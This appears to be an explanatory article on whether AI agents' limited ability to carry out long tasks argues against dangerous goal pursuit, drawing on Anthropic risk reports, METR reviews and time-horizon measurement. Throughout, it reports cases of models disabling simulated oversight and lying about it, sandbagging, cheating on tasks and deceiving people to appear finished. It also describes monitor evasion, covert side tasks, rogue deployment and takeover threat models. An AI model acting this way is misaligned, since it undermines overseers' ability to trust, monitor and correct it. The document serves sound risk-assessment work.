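# Limited long-horizon coherence as evidence against dangerous goal pursuit by AI

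## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Long-horizon coherence is the ability to keep a plan on track through a long task, noticing and fixing errors along the way. AI systems have long been worse at this than their skill at short tasks would suggest. Some developers and evaluators find this reassuring, because they reason that a system that cannot hold a long plan together cannot effectively pursue any dangerous goal. This argument is about a system's abilities, so it leaves open whether the system would pursue such a goal if it could.

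### Agents and misaligned goals

The argument is about AI agents. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the scaffold. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a web browser, a command line and a memory. A user states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent plans, takes an action with a tool, reads the result and picks the next action, repeating this loop until it finishes or gets stuck. People use agents for research, software engineering and customer service, with much less supervision than a chatbot needs.

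A misaligned goal is one that a system pursues but its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways such goals arise. In goal misspecification, developers train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, AI systems rewarded according to human feedback became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

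The worry is that a much more capable AI system might competently pursue a goal nobody intended, and that many different goals would lead it to the same harmful intermediate steps, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) gives the standard example of a superhuman agent that seizes power as a step towards some other end. The most extreme version of this worry is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Laboratory evidence is suggestive at most. When researchers told models to achieve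 a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so.

### Ability and propensity

Ability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when it is able to. A locksmith who never breaks into houses has the ability but not the propensity, while a would-be burglar with no tools has only the propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats propensity, in the case of loss of control, as how often and why systems use whatever abilities they have to undermine control. This kind of harm requires ability, propensity and an opportunity, such as access to important computer systems.

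In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues scored 13 models separately on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. Capability alone did not account for the differences in risk among the models. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the versions that reason step by step before answering scored higher on both capability and misaligned motive, so the two can rise together even though they are different things.

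Because the scores are multiplied, a capability score close to zero makes the product close to zero, however high the other scores are. Developers are drawn to limited capability as a reason for reassurance because it lets them set aside the much harder job of finding out what the system's goals are.

### Four kinds of safety argument

A developer who wants to release an AI system may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a safety case can use into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. A control argument is that monitoring, isolation and other restrictions would prevent the system from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument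 is that the system could cause the harm but reliably would not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of an AI adviser, with a record of good judgement, that the system is safe.

In an inability argument, a red team (people who play the adversary) lists the strategies by which the system or its users could bring about the harm. For each strategy, the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that any system capable of the strategy could complete. For example, one strategy on Clymer and colleagues' list is for a system to survive and copy itself on the internet while earning money, and a proxy task for it is to use a web browser to open an account on a marketplace for small paid jobs. The developer then makes a serious effort to get the system to complete the proxy tasks, including extra training on human demonstrations. If the system still fails, the developer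 must also show that it will remain unable to carry out the strategies as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at thinking up harmful strategies as the real adversaries, including the AI system itself.

Clymer and colleagues think such tests can give strong assurance about weak systems. They rate the tests poorly on whether they will keep working as systems improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. They expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability and later on the other three kinds.

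The argument from limited long-horizon coherence is an inability argument that uses an unusually general proxy, the length of task a system can complete, instead of a list of particular skills. Anthropic (2025) made this argument about its model Claude Opus 4. It described the model as unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those "requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action", and took this as a reason to doubt that the model could execute the many-step plans that many feared kinds of sabotage would require.

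### The premises

Two quantities make the argument precise. The time horizon, H, is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The required length, L, is the length of task that a given route to serious harm would require. Both are measured in the working time of a skilled human, so an agent that spends twenty minutes on a job that would take a programmer a day has completed a one-day task.

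1. Serious harm from an AI system's own goals requires carrying a plan through a task of length L.
2. The system's time horizon H falls well short of L.
3. H as measured is close to what the system could achieve in deployment, with better scaffolds, many copies and no sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability on a test).

Therefore the system cannot now pursue such goals effectively.

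The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and each of them could fail separately.

Premise 1 is a claim about every route to serious harm. There may be hundreds, each with its own L, and the argument depends on the shortest L. Anthropic conceded part of this in 2025, when it wrote that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that need extended and highly reliable execution, and less about harms that could result from one-off actions. The main test of premise 1 is therefore how long a plan serious harm would require. Another test is whether a harmful project can be divided up. People with poor memories and short attention spans finish long projects with the help of notes, deadlines and colleagues, and if a harmful project divides up in the same way, no single person or program has to handle all of it.

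Premise 2 depends on how evaluators measure H and on why agents fail, since some failures are much easier to fix than others. It could also become false as agents improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, supported both premise 1 and premise 2. It judged that loss of control would probably require autonomous operation over extended periods, and that agents were not capable of this. They failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The same passage gave seven months as the average doubling time of the horizon since 2019. How long the argument remains usable depends on how quickly H approaches L.

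H must fall well short of L because a better scaffold could lengthen H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is 2 hours and a better scaffold lengthens it tenfold, to 20 hours. That is still only a tenth of L if L is 200 hours, but it exceeds L if L is 10 hours. Clymer and colleagues call the gap a margin of safety and say it must be large, because nobody can predict what users will build around a model after its release. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019. For AI systems in general, they say it is hard to rule out that later additions, such as better scaffolds, will make them dangerous.

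Premise 3 extends the claim from laboratory tests to the real world. Tests can underestimate what models can do there, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for any given task. Scaffolds have surprised people before, as when prompting models to write out their reasoning step by step substantially raised their effective abilities. Models may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In some experiments, they scored lower on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Tests can also overestimate ability, since agents often do worse on real work, with its missing information and unfamiliar websites, than on tidy test tasks. Evidence on the net effect comes partly from experiments on how much more agents can do with memory, checking and teamwork, and partly from what long-running agents have done outside tests.

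Running many copies of a model raises a further difficulty, because H is a statement about probability. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails most ten-hour tasks, but not all of them. If a system had a 1% chance of carrying through some harmful plan, and 100 copies tried it independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance would be lower if the copies tended to fail at the same step, as copies of one model may well do. Anthropic argued about Opus 4 that a model attempting such plans would fail visibly often enough for its developers to notice and respond. This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody is watching and can step in, which makes it a control argument rather than an inability argument.

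### Three things called coherence

Whether copies fail at the same step is also a question about coherence, but in a different sense from the one in the premises. Writers on the subject use "coherence" for three properties, and an agent can have any one of them without the others.

The argument relies on the concept of long-horizon coherence, which depends less on avoiding mistakes than on correcting them. For example, someone moving house discovers on Thursday that she has hired the van for the wrong Saturday. She rebooks it, warns the friend who has the keys, and still sleeps in the new flat on the planned night.

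A second property is consistency of error, which Hägele and colleagues measure. Think of two bathroom scales. One always reads two kilograms too heavy. The other reads two kilograms too heavy half the time and two too light the other half. They are equally inaccurate on any single weighing, but the average of many weighings exposes the fault in the first scale and cancels it out in the second. Statisticians split the error accordingly:

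Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, which ranges from 0 to 1. The first scale has an error of 4 squared kilograms, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has the same error, all of it variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. For AI models, the researchers ask a fixed model the same question, usually at least 30 times, and see how much the wrong answers vary. A model with low error-incoherence can still be bad at the task, since it can be wrong in the same way every time.

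Goal stability, the remaining property, is whether a system pursues the same aims across separate conversations, copies and long runs. A system can have stable goals without much skill at carrying out plans, just as someone can be a vegetarian for forty years and still cook badly. Anthropic treated the two separately in 2025. In addition to its statement about tens of minutes, it claimed, with separate evidence, that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dangerous goals "stable across interactions".

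The three properties are easy to conflate because the feared scenario seems to require all of them. Hägele and colleagues describe that scenario as assuming systems that pursue the wrong objective and also "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon". Some people therefore take scattered errors as a sign that a model has no stable goal, or failure at long tasks as a sign that it has no significant goals. These inferences need separate evidence, and the three premises don't depend on them. A system could satisfy all three premises and still firmly hold a misaligned goal that it pursues badly.

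## Who has relied on the argument, and how has their use of it changed?

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, finished in October 2025, is the fullest statement of the argument by a developer. Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, excluding cases where a person with bad intentions plays the central part. The report was a trial run, because Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the capability threshold at which Anthropic expected to need one.

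### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

Anthropic built its case on three claims. The first two, already described, were that Opus 4 was unreliable beyond tens of minutes of autonomous work and that it was unlikely to hold stable dangerous goals. The third was that on complex tasks the model could not reliably hide its reasoning or what it had done, even when someone prompted it to. Anthropic acknowledged that the model might still do something clearly misaligned in rare, isolated cases.

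Anthropic based its claim about Opus 4's reliability on tests of autonomy and cybersecurity, informal use inside the company and the record of earlier models. Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks, even in small software projects, where the company had worked hardest to bring out its best performance. It sometimes got two- and three-digit sums wrong, called functions that did not exist in common programming libraries, and tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. The company thought it very unlikely that the model was faking its weakness. Reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next, so faking would have required a jump from real unreliability in earlier models to skilled pretence in Opus 4.

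Anthropic used this unreliability as a reason to think that long, complicated sabotage would fail, particularly if the model also had to keep it secret. It was also an indirect reason to trust the other evidence. Visible failures would expose sabotage even to fairly simple monitoring, which supported the claim about concealment. The results of three tests of covert skill also supported that claim. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model receives an innocent main task and a harmful side task and must finish the side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic added that it had little confidence that these tests had brought out the model's full ability.

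The claim about goals relied heavily on an alignment audit, in which investigators look for signs that a model has bad aims. An audit is much weaker evidence if the model can fool the auditors, and Anthropic thought Opus 4 could not, mainly because its abilities were limited and it was similar to earlier models. So if a later model became reliable, Anthropic would lose both the direct barrier to sabotage and part of its reason for believing the audit.

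Anthropic based its conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible" on four supports: the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and an incomplete set of monitoring and security measures. It wrote that weakening any one of them could increase the risk substantially. For each of nine pathways to catastrophe, it assessed how much reassurance each support gave. It was least able to rule out a deliberate leak of company secrets, which a model could presumably carry out without a long plan, and which is also the pathway furthest removed from direct catastrophic harm. By the time the report came out, Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it judged that the report covered neither.

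### METR's verdict on the pilot

Anthropic gave the unredacted report to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR works with AI companies under non-disclosure agreements, and the companies review its texts before publication. METR says that Anthropic's review changed none of its conclusions.

In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed with the report's claim about reliability, mostly agreed with its claims about concealment and goals, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. They had minor objections to the reliability claim. They thought Opus 4's weakness against prompts designed to trick it was barely evidence about its skill at complex tasks, and that a very expensive scaffold might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks. They added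 that an hour of reliable work would probably still be far less than sabotage would require.

METR was less satisfied with L itself. Anthropic had rated the complexity of the actions each pathway would require, but METR could not see how Anthropic had arrived at its ratings for two pathways, the targeted sabotage of safety research and the poisoning of later models' training data. METR wrote that, without precautions, sabotage of this kind could conceivably be within reach of current systems.

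METR's more serious worries were about concealment and goals. It thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without showing this in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic had therefore been too confident in its alignment assessments. METR still kept to its conclusion, because experience with previous models and "the very limited capabilities of Opus 4" made the problem less concerning. It relied on the model's inability where the evidence about its goals was weak. METR also told Anthropic that this argument would get harder to make, and recommended developing ways to put an upper bound on the capabilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

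### From a time horizon to a bound on risk

METR had already made a quantitative version of the argument about OpenAI's models. In August 2025 it concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers. The first was that AI systems would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise set off rapid growth in AI capabilities. The second was rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of people and keep those resources when people try to shut the systems down. METR reached the same conclusion in November after testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It regards both dangers as precursors of an AI takeover and considers the overall risk of a takeover low if systems are incapable of both, though it grants that there may be other routes.

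The reasoning starts from Codex-Max's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks, which was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Its 80% horizon was about half an hour. METR then looked for reasons why these figures might be too low. Counting runs with cheating as successes raised the 50% horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. OpenAI's own coding scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's.

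METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including that the company had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It had asked for similar assurances when evaluating GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how researchers in that evaluation also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped them conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Even in this form, the inability argument depended partly on the developer's statements and the model's written reasoning.

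Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR projected how capable OpenAI's systems might be six months later. It used many plausible combinations of Codex-Max's true horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models, and allowed for OpenAI having had equally capable models internally before their release. Only 2.5% of the projections for April 2026 exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR took as its worst case. METR believed that most other ways of extending the same trend would give an upper bound of less than 20 hours.

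Finally, METR judged that this bound fell short of what either danger would require. Agents at that level would probably still fail more than half the time at jobs that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. METR also thought that its tests overstated the agents' abilities. Systems that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

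Twenty hours is more than seven times the horizon METR measured for Codex-Max, so by METR's reckoning OpenAI's models could improve sevenfold in six months and still be too weak to pose either of the two dangers it assessed. METR had stopped assessing sabotage inside AI companies for this report, because it had trouble deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover and thought a convincing assessment would need much closer work with the developer. It did not assess the model's goals either, and did not need to, because its conclusion would hold whatever the model wanted, as long as the model was not hiding its abilities. METR warned that it had been making such projections for only about eight months and that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

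The *International AI Safety Report 2026* took a similar view of loss of control in general.

### Claude Opus 4.6: goals come first

When Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, "tens of minutes" no longer described what Anthropic's best model could do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model called it highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The report also changed the order of Anthropic's argument. It first makes two claims about goals: that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, and that an alignment assessment had found none in Opus 4.6. It then claims that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. Last, it argues that the model was limited in reasoning that it did not write down and in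 carrying out long-term plans, and that these limits made ambitious harm very difficult given Anthropic's security and monitoring.

The leading claim about Opus 4 had been that it was unreliable on complex tasks. For Opus 4.6, unreliability took up a single paragraph, as one of seven kinds of evidence that the model could not hide its goals. Anthropic noted that the model made errors with dates, tended to ignore available tools and had accidentally deleted files. It called these failures "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model lacked the consistency to keep a secret through many tests and monitored conversations.

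The claim about long-term plans had weaker support than its 2025 counterpart. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so they could no longer show what it couldn't do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better scaffolding and tools could make the model able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said it could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities by itself and struggled to revise its work when new information came in.

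Anthropic also had contrary evidence from a task that asks the model to make a piece of code run faster. It treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than double its result under the standard setup. Anthropic concluded that it was in a "gray zone" and that models in the near future would very likely cross its threshold.

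Anthropic now relied mainly on the model's goals and on monitoring. For each of eight pathways to catastrophe, it rated how much of an obstacle the model's lack of inclination to cause harm and the company's monitoring each posed. It rated lack of inclination a strong obstacle on three pathways and a moderate one on the other five, and monitoring a moderate obstacle on five and a weak one on three. It did not rate limited ability separately. Anthropic explained that it listed such limits only where they directly blocked a pathway, and that they more often helped indirectly, by making it likely that simple monitoring or testing would be enough. A few detected attempts could lead the company to withdraw or alter the model, so a model attempting sabotage would have to avoid almost every visible slip, and Opus 4.6 was probably not reliable enough for that.

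This argument combines inability and control, because a model needs less skill to carry out sabotage when monitoring is weaker. Anthropic also listed developments that would cast doubt on the whole assessment. One was a new model whose reasoning had improved as much as frontier models did in three months of early 2025. Another was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, where Opus 4.6 scored 18% or less. In a later risk report, Anthropic again used limited skill at long software tasks as supporting evidence.

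METR also reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR accepted the claims about training and the alignment assessment but marked itself "Uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals. It had two main disagreements with Anthropic.

METR had reservations about the evidence on goals. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and it knew of clearly misaligned but low-severity behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

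The other disagreement was over evidence of what the model could not do. METR considers an upper bound on what a model can do by itself critical for judging risk, and it did not think a survey of 16 employees could establish one. Five of them first answered that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. All five changed their answers after a follow-up, and METR wondered whether the follow-up had pressured them. It wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail, so that someone could test the predictions.

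With both kinds of evidence in question, METR relied on a third, Opus 4.6's record in public use. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. That record is weak evidence against the most worrying case, in which a misaligned model does nothing noticeable for months because it cannot risk getting caught. Anthropic itself raised this possibility but found it very unlikely for models at the current level, since it would have expected to see earlier failures first.

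### From long plans to staying undetected

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, strained two of the four supports from 2025 at once. It was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic admitted that this gap had led it to give less weight to the good record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) has a section on relevant abilities that includes opaque reasoning (thinking that does not show in the model's written text), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. All three bear on whether a model could misbehave unnoticed, and none of them measures how long a task the model can complete.

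Anthropic put the risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* links the increase partly to the model being far more skilled at autonomous research and engineering than its predecessors.

In May METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. Where progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived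 people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

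The conclusion still depends on the agents' inability, but the kind of inability has changed. In November 2025 METR had described agents that could not do enough work on their own. By the spring of 2026 they could do a great deal of work but lacked the skill to withstand people trying to stop them. That limitation protects people only where someone is watching the agents, so METR spent much of its effort on the companies' monitoring, which it found had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt. METR thought that the most advanced models would find it very hard to get past the monitors,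 because they needed to reason in writing on hard tasks.

A month later, METR's time-horizon measure failed to give a usable result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated on METR's tasks at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The first estimate is within the worst case that METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April, and the other two are far outside it.

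METR (2026) regarded none of the figures as robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It tested the model's abilities more than its goals because it thought ability was still the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control, though it expected goals to matter more as models improve.

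METR also drew reassurance from the model's misbehaviour. The cheating and the concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could come from a model with good goals or from one that is good at hiding bad goals, and a developer could tell the two apart only with a separate argument that models are too weak to hide their goals.

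### The August 2026 risk report and the reviews since

Anthropic tried to supply such an argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and an unreleased system that the company calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff used both systems heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release Model 2. OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so it could no longer argue that Astra lacked them.

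The case in the August report consists of eight claims. The first is again an inability claim, that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act without people noticing. The next three are about misalignment. Anthropic considered the expected harm from known misalignment to be low. It thought it very unlikely that the models had severe, undetected misalignment across most situations. It also considered the expected harm from undetected misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances to be low.

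Anthropic thought its safeguards were likely to prevent a catastrophe caused by known misalignment or by misalignment confined to particular circumstances, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one caused by undetected misalignment across most situations. Its confidence about that last case therefore comes mostly from its judgement that such misalignment isn't present. It based that judgement on experience with earlier models, its analysis of its training and the alignment assessment. The assessment is weaker evidence if the models are better at hiding things than Anthropic believes, a possibility the company listed first among the limitations of its argument.

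Anthropic's stated level of risk hardly changed during this period. It called the risk very low for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and in June 2026 it corrected the summary of Mythos 5's system card, the document that describes a model at release, from "low" to "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). But its reasons for the rating changed almost completely in eight months. Anthropic first relied on the model breaking down after tens of minutes, and later on its belief that it would catch a misbehaving model, which its staff by then used heavily.

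Reviewers have accepted the conclusion more readily than the reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review. The blogger thezvi summarized their verdict in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, which said that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

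The safeguards that replaced inability as the basis for judging models safe also have gaps. On 26 October Anthropic filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of selling shares to the public. In the filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledged that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. The company also warned that more capable models had become better at circumventing oversight, including by concealing misaligned objectives.

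METR has since reorganised its work around three questions, set out in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It proposes to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also wants to establish whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without getting caught, and to measure how much AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors. METR still evaluates what models can do autonomously, but it no longer proposes to bound the risk by the length of task a model can complete.

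## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

Most people who make the inability argument take their figure for H from METR. Its researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is a poor guide to what a system can do in the world. They found that the longer a task takes a skilled person, the less likely a model is to complete it. According to METR's post of the same name (2025), models at the time completed almost every task that takes people less than four minutes.

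### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR took its tasks from two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter ones. They cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task counts as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. For example, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. L has to follow the same rule, so if a harmful project splits into independent pieces, its L is the length of the longest piece.

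METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the ordinary average is 2.5 hours and the geometric mean is 2 hours. METR leaves out the times of failed attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking that the task worked.

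Next, METR chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it using a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, limiting the time and the amount of text the model can process. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work, and METR rescores those runs where necessary.

METR now has a human time and a set of successes and failures for every task. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from one minute to two. Its formula is:

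p = 1 / (1 + (t / H₅₀)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human and p is the probability that the model completes it. H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals H₅₀, the fraction in the inner brackets is 1 and p is one half, whatever the slope. METR picks the values of H₅₀ and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Rearranging the formula, as METR (2026) does, gives the horizon Hₚ for any success rate p:

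Hₚ = H₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so H₈₀ = H₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β).

All the times in these formulas are how long people take, not how long the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up fewer things and often write code in one go. An agent that runs all night may be working on something a programmer could do in an hour, so the length of a run is not evidence that the agent has a long time horizon.

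### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

On its original set of tasks, METR measured a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58

In other words, each time a task gets about 2.7 times longer (one natural-log unit), the odds of success shrink by about 44%. For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes:

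p = 1 / (1 + (480 / 289)^0.58) ≈ 0.43

The curve gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of completing a task well beyond its 50% horizon. The chance falls to about 22% for a 40-hour task and is still 10% at around 200 hours, or five working weeks. The 200-hour figure is unreliable because it extrapolates far past the tasks METR ran. But the slow decline makes the problem of many copies worse, because a model keeps some chance of success even on plans several times longer than H₅₀.

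Repeated attempts help if a model with a 50% success rate has an even chance on every task, but not if it always completes the same half of the tasks and fails the rest. METR found that GPT-5 was between these two cases: on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it several times would therefore raise the share of tasks it completes at least once from about half to about two thirds. The remaining third would probably need a better model or a better scaffold.

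Progress looks smaller when measured by the 80% horizon. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's original figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those figures give a steeper slope, about 0.81, and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but almost the same 80% horizon. On this reading, the newer model was much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones.

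That reading may partly be an artefact of the curve. One of the paper's main authors points out in a METR note that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at anything. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found a related problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with human time. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls at the edge of this flat stretch, where it is hard to locate exactly where the success rate crosses 80%.

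Fithian concludes that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A margin of safety between H and L given as a multiple of H therefore represents a different gap in difficulty depending on the size of H.

The uncertainty in H₅₀ is large. METR estimates it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its data (first groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts) and refitting the curve to each sample. For Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the note on limitations, its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

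### Measured horizons since 2025

METR has changed the measure twice since it published Opus 4.5's result. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) says the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, although GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half. In March it corrected a mistake in the fitting program, which had included a penalty that pulled the results away from the best fit. The correction lowered recent models' estimates by up to 20%.

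| Model | METR's first figure | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 min | 1 h* |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | – | at least 16 h |
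| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h |

\* Before the correction of March 2026.

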